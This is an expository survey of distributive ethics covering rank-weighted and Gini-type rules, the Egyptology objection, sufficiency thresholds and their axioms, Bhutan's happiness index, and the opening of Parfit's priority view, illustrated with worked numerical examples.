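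In a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults, respondents compared their own lives with alternatives and could answer "Don't know", which 26 per cent did. These respondents took longer to answer, and the uncertainty varied with their health, which suggests real difficulty rather than carelessness. The choice of α made a large difference to the results. Only 42 per cent of the people in the bottom tenth at α = 0 were still there at α = 1, and the Gini index changed by up to five points.

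Using the lower bound protects anyone who might be badly off, but in the survey, two thirds of the people it placed in the bottom tenth had answered "Don't know". These people tended to have higher incomes, and they displaced others whose wellbeing was clearly low. Using the upper bound protects people with clearly low wellbeing but may miss someone who is badly off and unsure how to compare their life with others. Leximin is especially sensitive to this choice because it gives whoever is at the bottom first claim on all resources.

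## Weights by rank, separability and the Egyptology objection

Rank-weighted rules are continuous and favour the worse off, and they need neither a zero point nor a threshold. However, they violate separability, so the choice between two policies can depend on people whom neither policy affects. The best-known objection to this, which is about ancient Egyptians, was first raised against average utilitarianism but also applies to rank weights.

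### From measuring poverty to the generalized Gini

Rank weights became popular in economics through work on poverty. Governments usually measured poverty by counting the people below a poverty line. This count doesn't change when poor people become poorer, or when money moves from the very poor to the slightly less poor. Adding up how far each poor person falls short of the line corrects the first fault but not the second. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, therefore multiplied each shortfall by the person's rank among the poor, with 1 for the least poor.

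Suppose the poverty line is $10 a day and three people are below it, on $2, $5 and $8. Their shortfalls are 8, 5 and 2, and with weights of 3, 2 and 1 the weighted total is 36. If a dollar moves from the poorest person to the least poor of the three, there are still three poor people and their shortfalls add up to 15 as before, but the weighted total rises to 38.

Sen gave two reasons for using ranks as weights. The first came from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a points system for elections in 1781. Borda argued that if we know only the order of the candidates, we may as well treat each step as equally large. The second was that poverty is partly relative, so people feel more deprived the lower they stand. Sen admitted that the weights were arbitrary and had the odd consequence that a person's weight can change when only someone else's income does. If the person on $8 falls to $1, the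 person on $2 is no longer the poorest, and the weight on their shortfall drops from 3 to 2.

In a large population, Sen's measure very nearly becomes the Gini coefficient if we include everyone instead of only the poor and measure shortfalls from the mean income instead of the poverty line. Weymark and Donaldson (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, extended the Gini to the family with the parameter δ described in the first section. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, then extended it to the generalized Gini, which allows any set of weights that falls from the worst off to the best off.

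These rules satisfy a limited form of separability. Blackorby and Donaldson (1980), in *Ethical Indices for the Measurement of Poverty*, showed that a poverty index has ethical content only if the underlying social welfare function makes any group of poor people separable from everyone richer. Rank weights meet this condition because changes in richer people's wellbeing don't affect anyone else's weight as long as the richer people stay richer. But unaffected people can still affect how policies are ranked if they are poorer than the people a policy affects, or rank between them.

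### Ancient Egyptians and the average

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by mean wellbeing, even when they contain different numbers of people. For a fixed population, the mean and the total always give the same ranking. If a policy changes how many people exist, the totals are divided by different numbers and the rankings can differ. For example, 10 people at level 8 have a higher mean than 100 people at level 2 (8 against 2) but a lower total (80 against 200).

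*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) traces the Egyptology objection to the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In 1981 McMahan pointed out that, if the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether someone should have a child depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. In 1984 Derek Parfit replaced the Stone Age with ancient Egypt and objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

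Suppose ten people are alive today at level 6, ten people lived in ancient Egypt, and a couple could have a child who would also be at level 6.

| Level of the Egyptians | Mean without the child | Mean with the child | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.00 | 6.95 | +6 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.05 | +6 |

Under the average rule, the child makes the world worse if the Egyptians lived well and better if they lived badly. Under the sum rule, the child adds 6 in both cases.

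We could leave past people out of the average, but then the early death of anyone below the average would raise it. The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed taking the mean within each generation and adding up the means. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the same problem then arises with distant contemporaries. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the wellbeing of Egyptians she could never meet or hear about. On Grill's view, a change that makes everybody worse off can also count as an improvement. Suppose the first generation has two people at 21 and 31, and the second has one person at 11. The means are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone's wellbeing falls by 1 and the person who was at 21 is born a generation later, the means become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

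The sum rule avoids the Egyptology objection but implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living is better. Priority rules make this worse because they can rank the larger population higher even when its total wellbeing is lower. If the rule sums the square roots of wellbeing levels, ten people at level 9 (total wellbeing 90) score 30, while thirty-one people at level 1 (total wellbeing 31) score 31. One repair is to count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some critical level, which keeps the rule separable.

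Ranking populations by mean wellbeing avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can make adding a miserable person better than adding happy ones. Tarsney and colleagues calculate that if ten people are at level 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the mean to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5.

### Able, Baker and Rick

For a fixed population, the mean is as separable as the sum, so the Egyptology objection no longer applies to the mean. The objection does apply to rank weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three people. Moving from outcome x to outcome y raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90. Rick lives far from both, perhaps in ancient Egypt or on Mars, and is equally well off in x and y. The weights are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. The last row of the table extends the example to a case where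 Rick is the best off.

| Rick's level | Score of x | Score of y | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 228 | x |
| 70 | 390 | 392 | y |
| 110 | 460 | 452 | x |

When Rick is at 70, he ranks between the other two, so Able has a weight of 3 and Baker a weight of 1. Able's gain is then worth 12 and Baker's loss 10. When Rick is at 10, he has the weight of 3 and Able's falls to 2, so Able's gain is worth only 8. When Rick is at 110, Able's weight is 3 again, but Baker's rises to 2, so Baker's loss is worth 20.

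The better outcome is y if Rick is between 52 and 92, and x if he is below or above that range. So if Rick's life steadily improved from 10 to 110, the ranking would change twice. His wellbeing matters only because it determines whether he ranks between two people he will never meet. It's hard to see this as concern for Rick, who gains nothing from either choice, or as a consistent response to how badly off he is.

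Maximin violates separability more mildly, because an unaffected person can turn a strict ranking into a tie but can never reverse it. With Rick at 70, maximin ranks y first because the lowest level rises from 50 to 54. With Rick at 10, the lowest level is 10 in both outcomes, so they tie. Such ties are a serious problem in practice. In a country of millions, someone a policy doesn't affect is almost always worse off than everyone it does affect, so maximin ranks the options equally.

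Leximin then compares the next lowest levels, where Able's 54 is higher than 50, so it ranks y first in both cases. Inserting the same level into two sorted lists, or removing it from both, never changes which list is higher at the first place where they differ. Leximin is therefore separable even though, like rank weights, it depends on the order of people's wellbeing levels.

### Regional and national rankings

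Under a separable rule, a city deciding whether to close a hospital needs data only on the people who would gain or lose. Under a rank-weighted rule, it also needs to know how many people in the rest of the country rank above, below and between them, so better data on distant people could reverse the decision.

The city could instead apply the rule to its own residents, but separate regional rankings may conflict with the national one. In the next example, each region has two people and is considering a local reform. The weights correspond to the Gini index: 3 and 1 for two people, and 7, 5, 3 and 1 for four.

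| | Levels before | Levels after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor region | (10, 20) | (11, 18) | 50 | 51 |
| Rich region | (30, 40) | (31, 38) | 130 | 131 |
| Whole country | (10, 20, 30, 40) | (11, 18, 31, 38) | 300 | 298 |

Each reform is an improvement in its own region's ranking, but together they make the country worse. The conflict arises because the person at 20 is the better off of the two people in the poor region but the second worst off in the country. That person's losses count a third as much as the other resident's gains in the regional ranking, and five sevenths as much in the national one.

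Economists call the principle that rules out such conflicts *subgroup consistency*. It requires that if one group's situation improves by its own ranking and no other group's gets worse, the whole population's situation improves. The sum rule and the priority rule satisfy it because the national score is the total of the regional scores. A government that uses either rule can let regions decide local matters, while one that uses rank weights has to check every regional decision against the national distribution or accept that local improvements may add up to a national loss.

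### A cautious chooser behind the veil of ignorance

Supporters of rank weights need a good reason to accept these costs. In 2017 the philosopher Lara Buchak derived the weights from a version of Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. Buchak's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, but follows *risk-weighted* expected utility theory instead of maximising expected utility. This theory allows a cautious person to give extra weight to the worse possibilities.

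Suppose that three people are at 100, 200 and 300. The chooser is certain to get at least 100, has a two-thirds chance of getting another 100, and has a one-third chance of getting 100 more on top of that. Harsanyi's observer multiplies each of these amounts by its probability, which gives the mean, 200. A cautious chooser might multiply by the square of the probability instead:

100 + (4/9 × 100) + (1/9 × 100) ≈ 156.

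This is equivalent to a rank-weighted rule that gives the three people the Gini index's weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from the worst off up. The chooser would rather have everyone at 160 than take an equal chance of 100, 200 or 300.

Anyone who accepts the independence axiom of expected utility theory has to reject this argument. Behind the veil, the chooser has the same one-third chance of being Rick under x and y, so by independence Rick's level can't affect the ranking. Separability between people rules out the same effect, and Buchak's chooser violates both conditions. The argument will therefore persuade people who already think that a rational person may weight risks in this way. Others can keep expected utility theory and express caution through a concave function of wellbeing, which leads to a priority rule, or they can deny that we should judge distributions from behind a veil.

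### Relative priority

Buchak's *Relative Priority* (2023) defends rank weights without the veil. It distinguishes the value of a person's wellbeing from its weight in the overall good. In a long-jump competition, an athlete's score might be two thirds of their best jump plus one third of their second best. How much a 7.9-metre jump adds to the score depends on the athlete's other jumps, but its length does not. Similarly, the value of Able's wellbeing is the same whatever happens to Rick, but its weight depends on who else there is. Buchak thinks worse-off people get more weight because how good a society is depends more on how its worse-off members live.

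On this view, inequality isn't bad in itself. The view also values the gains of a person who is alone in the world as that person would. If Ann is the only person, raising her wellbeing from 100 to 200 is exactly as good as raising it from 200 to 300. A priority rule ranks the first gain higher, although by assumption the two are equally good for Ann and nobody else exists.

It may still seem more important to help someone who is constantly hungry than someone who is comfortable, even when no one else has a competing claim. Buchak replies that a daily sandwich does far more for a hungry person's wellbeing than for a comfortable person's. To benefit someone with enough to eat, a low-paid job and a minor ailment by the same amount, we might have to cure the ailment and add a huge pay rise. When the benefits are equal, Buchak finds it hard to believe that one matters more. Readers who disagree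 can apply rank weights to a concave function of wellbeing, a combination that Buchak calls hybrid prioritarianism.

This combination also helps with a problem that pure rank weights have in large populations. Ranks don't show how far apart people are. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person is at level 1, the next worst off is at 90 and everyone else is higher. With the Gini weights, a small gain to the person at 1 counts only about a millionth more than the same gain to the person at 90. A priority rule with γ = 1 would count it 90 times as much. Rank weights therefore do little for a few people in extreme hardship who would gain slightly less from help than the people ranked just above them. If everyone were instead spread out between 90 and 91, a gain to the worst-off person would count about two million times as much as the same gain to the best-off person, though their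 lives are almost equally good.

Buchak answers the Egyptology objection by arguing that the good is always the good of some group. For the group that consists of Able and Baker, with weights of 2 and 1, x is better than y by 200 to 198, whatever Rick's level is. For the group of all three, Rick's level matters, but he is a member of that group. Buchak leaves open which group's good we should promote, and compares this choice to familiar conflicts between the good of a family, a country and humanity.

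We could consider only the people a choice affects. This restores some of the convenience of separability but can produce a cycle. To see how, we can keep Rick at 70 and add a third outcome, z, in which all three people are 0.1 worse off than in y.

- x is better than y, because only Able and Baker are affected, and x wins by 200 to 198.
- y is better than z, because everyone is better off in y.
- z is better than x, because all three people are affected, and z wins by 391.4 to 390.

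A government that wants a transitive ranking therefore has to choose one group and keep to it, and that choice affects the relative weight of people's gains. With the Gini weights in a large population, a person's weight is proportional to the share of people who are better off than they are. A gain to someone better off than 20 per cent of their country then counts four times as much as the same gain to someone better off than 80 per cent. If the government also counts the people of an equally populous country where everyone is richer than anyone in the first, the first gain counts only one and a half times as much as the second, because everyone in the first country is now in the bottom half of the combined population.

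### Temkin's asteroid

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that the wellbeing of people unaffected by a choice can sometimes rightly influence it. In one example, space travellers can make a sacrifice to divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. The inhabitants are much better off than people on other planets in the first version and much worse off in the second, but their own wellbeing and the benefit are the same in both. Temkin argues that the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second version.

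Rank weights can explain this. Suppose there are two planets with one inhabitant each, ignore the travellers' own ranks, and give the worse-off inhabitant a weight of 2 and the better-off a weight of 1. Raising the first inhabitant's wellbeing from 50 to 60 adds 20 to the score if the other is at 100, but only 10 if the other is at 10. Under a prioritarian rule that adds up the square roots of wellbeing, the same gain adds about 0.67 in both cases.

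Prioritarians can reply that the benefit has the same value in both versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But in the first version we also have a reason to regret that the asteroid can't go to another planet, where people are worse off and need it more. This accounts for much of the unease about helping a rich planet. The regret doesn't give the travellers any reason to sacrifice more in the second version, so a prioritarian has to reject that part of Temkin's judgement.

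Temkin also points out that we feel for poor people in the United States because of how they compare with other Americans, although they are very well off by historical standards. The legal scholar Matthew Adler's account of fairness suggests a reply. Someone who lives among much richer people can lose power, status and self-respect, but these losses already lower their wellbeing. Adler sees no reason to count the comparison a second time when we weigh that person's claim against other people's.

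This reply doesn't apply to the asteroid, since Temkin holds the inhabitants' wellbeing fixed. But the example leaves open when the people on the other planets live. Suppose they all died out a million years ago. Their lifetime wellbeing still determines how the inhabitants rank, so rank weights still favour the larger sacrifice if those civilisations flourished and the smaller one if they were wretched. The travellers would need to find out how well these extinct people lived before deciding how much to give up, which is the Egyptology objection again.

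## Sufficiency thresholds: enough for everyone, from Frankfurt to the recent axioms

Rank weights depend on how each person compares with others, which makes extinct civilisations relevant. A sufficiency rule compares each person only with a fixed level that counts as enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its modern form in 1987, arguing that inequality is "of no moral consequence" once everyone has enough.

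Frankfurt was writing about money, and he used "enough" to mean an amount a person can reasonably be content with. Hun Chung points out in *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) that this amount depends on people's aims and circumstances, so it may differ between people.

Frankfurt also described a case in which equal shares are disastrous. Ten people each need five units of some resource, such as a medicine, to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four, all ten die, but if eight people get five each, those eight live. Frankfurt concluded that when there isn't enough for everyone, we should generally maximise the number of people who have enough. Bringing someone closer to having enough doesn't necessarily help them, since a fourth unit is no use to someone who needs five.

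In 2003 the philosopher Roger Crisp applied the idea to wellbeing. Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* recounts Crisp's example of a spare bottle of expensive wine that could go to a rich or a super-rich resident of Beverly Hills. If both would enjoy it equally, every priority rule favours the merely rich person, but Crisp thinks it doesn't matter who gets it. He sets the threshold at the point where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. The spectator would feel compassion for a hungry person but not for a rich person without the wine. Crisp gives more weight to people who are worse off below the threshold, and puts any non-trivial benefit to people below it before any benefit to people above it.

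A prioritarian can reply that the preference for the rich person is slight. If the rich person is at level 80, the super-rich person is at level 90, and γ is 1, a small gain to the rich person counts only 1.125 times as much as the same gain to the super-rich person, but Crisp thinks the extra weight should be zero.

### The positive and negative theses

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims that supporters of sufficiency had treated as one. The *positive thesis* is that people living above some threshold is important. The *negative thesis* is that certain other distributive principles, such as equality and priority, are irrelevant. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

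The positive thesis is popular. Alcantud and colleagues find it in Canada's health system, which guarantees basic care to everyone and leaves some further treatment to additional insurance, and in American debates about schools. In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed unequal funding per pupil but acknowledged that every student should get an adequate education.

The negative thesis is harder to accept. If everyone in a country has enough and the government needs to raise a tax that would leave nobody below the threshold, the thesis implies that it makes no difference whether the burden falls on billionaires or on people just above the line. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, cites warnings that growing inequality harms economic growth and social mobility. Frankfurt can treat such effects as reasons to limit inequality if they leave people without enough, but this reply doesn't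 cover the tax example, in which everyone still has enough.

In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), the philosopher Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with the weaker claim that our reasons to benefit people change, but do not necessarily disappear, once they have enough. Timmer (2021) observes that writers usually define sufficientarianism by two of three theses, and this "shift thesis" is the third. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields's position as agnostic about inequality above the threshold, rather than indifferent to it.

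A formula can satisfy the shift thesis without giving anyone absolute priority. With a threshold of 5, we could count a small gain at any lower level w as √(5/w) times its size, and every gain above the threshold at its actual size. The extra weight shrinks to zero at the threshold. Each person adds 2√(5w) to the score if they are below 5, and w + 5 otherwise. Among the four policies from the first section, this rule puts P1 (1, 4, 9, 10) narrowly ahead of P2 (2, 4, 8, 9), by 42.42 to 42.27. The sum rule also ranks P1 first, although P1 leaves the worst-off person at 1. The rule with the threshold satisfies strong Pareto, separability and continuity, but it is so close to a priority rule that many supporters of sufficiency would want something stronger.

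### People far below the line and everyone above it

The headcount and shortfall versions rank the same four policies differently. The last column of this table gives the shortfall score, again with square roots. Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, gives the general formula for such capped sums.

| Policy | Wellbeing | Capped at 5 | People with enough | Sum of square roots of capped levels |
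|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1, 4, 9, 10) | (1, 4, 5, 5) | 2 | 7.47 |
| P2 | (2, 4, 8, 9) | (2, 4, 5, 5) | 2 | **7.89** |
| P3 | (1, 5, 5, 9) | (1, 5, 5, 5) | **3** | 7.71 |
| P4 | (3, 4, 4, 4) | (3, 4, 4, 4) | 0 | 7.73 |

The headcount ranks P3 first because it gives no weight to the first person's gain under P2, which would still leave them far below 5. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, give a starker example. With a threshold of 10, the headcount ranks (10, 2, 1) above (9, 8, 8), because only the first list has anyone with enough. An agency that follows this rule would therefore favour helping people just below the threshold.

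The shortfall version does help people far below the threshold, but it gives no weight to gains or losses above it. Cato compares (9, 10,000) with (11, 11), again with a threshold of 10. Both versions rank the second list higher, although moving from the first to the second gives one person 2 more units and leaves the other with 9,989 fewer.

This neglect can lead to the same problem that maximin has with people who are hard to help. Suppose one person is at level 1 and gains 0.01 from each unit of money, while many others are at level 6 and would each gain 0.1 per unit. With a threshold of 5, the shortfall version requires spending 400 units on the person at level 1, for a total gain of 4. The same money would have given the others a total gain of 40. If that person could never rise above level 2 but each extra unit still helped a little, the spending would never stop.

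The philosopher Robert Huseby, whom Cato and Chung quote, calls this "the problem of waste" and accepts it as a drawback of concern for the badly off. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits avoids some of this waste. However, a hundred trivial benefits to one person can add up to a large one, so the exception applies if we consider them separately but not if we consider them together.

### Axioms for the headcount

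Philosophers had debated sufficiency for decades before economists worked out which principles lead to it. Alcantud and colleagues measure wellbeing from 0, the worst possible level, to 1, the best. They prove that the headcount is the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: raising people's levels never makes an outcome worse.
- *Separability*: the levels of unaffected people don't matter.
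- *Prioritarian threshold*: there is some level, between 0 and 1, such that having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it and all the others at any common level, however high.
- *Absolute individual improvement*: if outcome a is better than outcome b, and we raise one person to level 1 in a, then a is still at least as good as b, whatever happens to that same person in b.

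For example, if there are two people and the threshold is 0.5, the axioms together imply that (0.2, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.3), which each have one person above the threshold, are equally good.

1. Assume that (0.2, 0.7) is better. Raise the second person to 1 in this outcome and to 0.5 in the other. By absolute individual improvement, (0.2, 1) is at least as good as (0.9, 0.5).
2. By the threshold axiom, (0.5, 0.5) is better than (0.2, 1). By monotonicity, (0.9, 0.5) is at least as good as (0.5, 0.5), and so it is better than (0.2, 1). This contradicts the first step.
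3. If we assume instead that (0.9, 0.3) is better, the same argument with the two people's roles exchanged also leads to a contradiction.

So it doesn't matter which of the two people has enough, even though none of the axioms requires impartiality. Alcantud and colleagues derive anonymity in general from the same four axioms.

Absolute individual improvement is a very demanding axiom, and the sum rule violates it. The sum rule ranks (0.9, 0.4) above (0.6, 0.5), because the first person is better off by 0.3 and the second is worse off by only 0.1. If the first person's wellbeing rises to 1 in the first outcome and 0.95 in the second, their gain shrinks to 0.05 and the sum rule reverses its ranking. The axiom doesn't allow this reversal, so the second person may have to bear the same loss for a much smaller gain to the first. Alcantud and colleagues aim to analyse the headcount rather than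 defend it, and they say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable must reject the headcount.

They also derive the headcount from a liberal principle of *noninterference*. If society prefers a to b, and one person's level then rises in both outcomes or falls in both, society should not reverse its preference against that person. Combined with the threshold axiom and separability, this principle again leaves only the headcount. But an earlier theorem shows that any complete, transitive ranking that satisfies both noninterference and weak Pareto makes one person a dictator. Supporters of the headcount who want to break its ties in favour of outcomes that are better for everyone must therefore give up this liberal defence.

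### From one threshold to infinitely many

In 2022 Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga proposed a shortfall rule that does satisfy strong Pareto. It first compares two outcomes by

the sum of g(wᵢ) − g(θ) over everyone below θ.

If these sums are equal, it compares the same sum over everyone above θ. They call the rule *critical-level sufficientarianism*, after the critical level for new lives in population ethics.

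Counting people who have enough and measuring shortfalls differ more when population size can change. With a threshold of 10, the headcount prefers (10, 10, 5, 5) to (10, 5) because two people have enough instead of one. The shortfall version prefers (10, 5) because one person is below the line instead of two. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) uses a threshold to compare populations of different sizes, not to give priority to people below it. One population must beat the other by a set margin to count as better. The paper ranks populations of the same size by the plain sum of wellbeing.

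Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, extend the critical-level rule to any number of thresholds. The thresholds divide wellbeing into bands, and gains in a lower band have absolute priority over gains in a higher one. Within a band, the rule adds up gains and may give more weight to the worse off.

We can compare the same four policies with a rule that gives all gains within a band the same weight. With one threshold at 5, the totals of the levels capped at 5 are 15, 16, 16 and 15 for P1 to P4. P2 and P3 are tied, and P2 wins because its people have more wellbeing above the threshold. If we add a second threshold at 3, the rule first compares the totals of the levels capped at 3, which are 10, 11, 10 and 12. P4 now wins, as it does under leximin.

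The number of thresholds thus connects rules that seem to have little in common. With no thresholds, the family contains the sum rule and the priority rules. With one, it contains the critical-level rule. With a threshold at every fraction, there is one between any two different levels, and the result is leximin.

Nakada and Sakamoto prove that these are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, the milder form of Pigou–Dalton and continuity between neighbouring thresholds. Requiring full continuity would rule out the thresholds, leaving only the sum rule and the priority rules. Anyone who accepts the other principles therefore has to decide how many levels of wellbeing, if any, are important enough to justify a break in continuity.

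### The jump at the threshold

Chung objected in 2017 that sufficiency rules violate continuity, so tiny differences near the threshold can change a ranking. If the second person in P3 is at 4.99 instead of 5, the number of people with enough falls from three to two, and P3 ties with P1 and P2.

The philosopher Ben Davies replied that outcomes with almost the same wellbeing may differ greatly in something else that matters, such as autonomy. Cato and Chung agree that this is possible, but argue that if the threshold is a level of autonomy, a tiny difference in autonomy can still change the ranking. They prove that the headcount remains discontinuous when it combines wellbeing with any number of other considerations.

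The philosopher Lasse Nielsen argues that values such as autonomy and contentment are *satiable*, meaning that a person can have them in full and then gain no more. He concludes that examples that use ever larger numbers mislead us. But autonomy could rise steadily with a person's resources until it is complete and then stay constant, and a rule that adds up such amounts is continuous. Satiability therefore supports the shortfall version that ignores everything above the threshold, but not the headcount.

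Chung's other objection was that shortfall rules fail in cases like Frankfurt's, where they seem to recommend giving everyone four units, so that everyone dies. Whether they do recommend this depends on what the numbers measure. If people who get four units die just as they would with none, the medicine adds nothing to their wellbeing, and even the sum rule and the priority rule favour saving eight people. The objection is more serious if each unit does some good but reaching the threshold is especially important. Even then, Cato, unlike his co-author, thinks that two people with ten units between them might rightly take five each when the threshold is ten.

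To give the answer that Chung wants, Cato and Chung construct a hybrid rule. It scores an outcome by

the sum of g(wᵢ) − g(α) over everyone below θ, where α is at least θ.

If α equals θ, only shortfalls count. A higher α adds a fixed penalty, g(α) − g(θ), for each person below the threshold, however close they are to it. If g is the square root and the threshold is 5, P2 ranks above P3 while the penalty is below about 0.18 (an α of about 5.83). Above that, P3 ranks higher, as it does under the headcount. Cato and Chung criticise their own rule because it gives the desired answer only if the penalty is set large enough, and because any penalty brings back the jump at the threshold.

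They suggest replacing sufficiency with Chung's *prospect utilitarianism*, which adds up a function of each person's wellbeing that Chung adapted from psychological research on gains and losses. The function gets steeper as a person approaches the threshold from below and flatter as they rise above it, so reaching the threshold is important, but there is no jump there as there is with the headcount. The rule can still neglect the people who are worst off. Because the function is steeper near the threshold, taking wellbeing from someone far below it to help someone just short of it can count as an improvement.

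### Why put the threshold there?

A threshold based on basic needs is much lower than one that requires friendship, respect and a flourishing life. Casal found it surprising that supporters of sufficiency attach so much importance to a threshold when they are so unsure where it lies.

Cato responds by using a range of thresholds. One outcome is better than another only if the headcount ranks it higher at every threshold in the range. If the range runs from 10 to 50, (11, 11) is no longer better than (9, 10,000), because the headcount ranks the first list higher at a threshold of 10 and the second higher at 20. But (51, 51) is better than (9, 10,000) at every threshold. The rich person may still have to give up almost everything, but only if the poor person rises from below the whole range to above it. However, the rule leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, and someone still has to choose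 the ends of the range.

Segall thinks thresholds have a more basic problem than vagueness, which is that no value explains why any threshold should matter. He makes this objection only to claims about how good outcomes are, not to claims about what people owe each other.

He first asks for whom it is better when someone crosses the threshold. Sufficientarians would give a spoonful of caviar to a hungry homeless person rather than a wealthy enthusiast, even if it would add equally to the wellbeing of either, so their reason can't be that the homeless person gains more. Society as a whole doesn't always gain either. With a threshold of 20, sufficiency rules rank (21, 22) above (19, 25), although the total is lower. Crisp's appeal to compassion doesn't answer the question, because it concerns the person who gives. If someone escapes poverty by striking gold, the outcome is better although nobody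 has shown any compassion.

Sufficiency rules can even recommend an option that is better for nobody. Agnes is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 11, and must choose between two treatments without knowing her level. The first would raise her to 10 if she is at 0 and leave her at 11 otherwise. The second would leave her at 0 or raise her from 11 to 21. Her expected wellbeing is 10.5 either way, but with a threshold of 20, the headcount version favours the second treatment. The shortfall version has a similar problem. If Bob can have either 21 for certain or an even chance of 19 or 30, it favours the certain 21, although his expected wellbeing is 24.5 with the gamble.

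Segall concludes that the threshold needs an impersonal value, one that makes an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians to the greater value of benefits to the worse off. Segall rejects virtue, desert, autonomy, priority and fairness as grounds for a threshold.

This argument by elimination has a weakness: his list may be incomplete, as he admits. He also allows prioritarians to say that a benefit is simply worth more when its recipient is worse off. Supporters of sufficiency could likewise say that a benefit is simply worth more when it relieves deprivation. They would still have to explain why this extra value ends at one particular level, whereas a priority rule has no such level.

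### Groups that chose a floor

In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began testing which principle of distribution people would choose without knowing their own place in society. They put students into groups of five and taught them four principles. The students discussed these and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then assigned each student at random to an income class in a distribution that fitted the group's principle, and paid them accordingly.

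The following example, with incomes in thousands of dollars, shows how the principles differ.

| Income class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Second | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Third | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Fourth | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Lowest | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Maximising the average income selects A, and maximising the lowest income, as in Rawls's difference principle, selects D. The other two principles maximise the average within a limit the group sets. An income floor of 13 selects C, and a maximum gap of 15 between the highest and lowest incomes selects B.

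Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported results for 81 groups from the United States, Canada and Poland in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. About 78 per cent chose to maximise average income with a floor, and about 12 per cent chose to maximise it without a floor. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income.

These results support the positive thesis better than the negative one. The groups wanted a guaranteed minimum, but they also wanted higher average incomes above it. The experiment doesn't separate concern for the poor from a desire to insure oneself, since each student might have ended up in the lowest class. The principles also applied to income, not wellbeing. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income and the five classes are equally large, the sum rule also selects C. A group of utilitarians could therefore have voted for a floor because it was the option closest to their view.

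### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index applies sufficiency thresholds to the country's whole population. It uses 33 indicators in nine equally weighted areas of life, including health, education, use of time, community and living standards. Each indicator has a sufficiency cut-off, and exceeding it adds nothing to a person's score. In the original 2010 version, the cut-offs included six years of schooling, eight hours of sleep and a household income per person of one and a half times the poverty line.

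A second threshold applies to the person as a whole. Someone who reaches the cut-offs in indicators worth at least 66 per cent of the total weight counts as happy, and the index ignores their remaining shortfalls. Everyone else counts in proportion to the weight of the cut-offs they have reached. The formula is

share of happy people + (share of other people × their average sufficiency).

In the 2022 survey, 48.1 per cent of people were happy and the others had an average sufficiency of about 58 per cent, which gives an index of 0.781. The index was 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

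The index therefore combines a shortfall measure with a headcount, much like Cato and Chung's hybrid rule. Someone who rises from 30 to 31 per cent sufficiency adds 0.01 to their score, while someone who rises from 65 to 66 per cent adds 0.35, because they now count as fully happy. Among people who stay below 66 per cent, the index gives no priority to the worst off, so a rise from 20 to 30 per cent counts the same as a rise from 50 to 60.

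Bhutan also reports the headcount at two other thresholds, which shows how much it depends on the threshold chosen. In 2022, 93.6 per cent of people had at least 50 per cent sufficiency, but only 9.5 per cent had at least 77 per cent.

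## Priority to the worse off: Parfit's 1991 lecture and the debate it began

A priority rule favours the worse off without a threshold. A few philosophers and economists had discussed such rules earlier, but the main debate began in 1991, when Derek Parfit gave the Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas.

### Nagel's two children

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit supplies the figures:

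| Move | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The sum rule favours the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the healthy child has more to gain, and said choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision. Parfit saw a different reason for the same choice and named it the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The figures measure benefits, not money, so a rise from 9 to 10 is as large a benefit as a rise from 24 to 25. Without that assumption, we couldn't ask whether the smaller benefit matters more.

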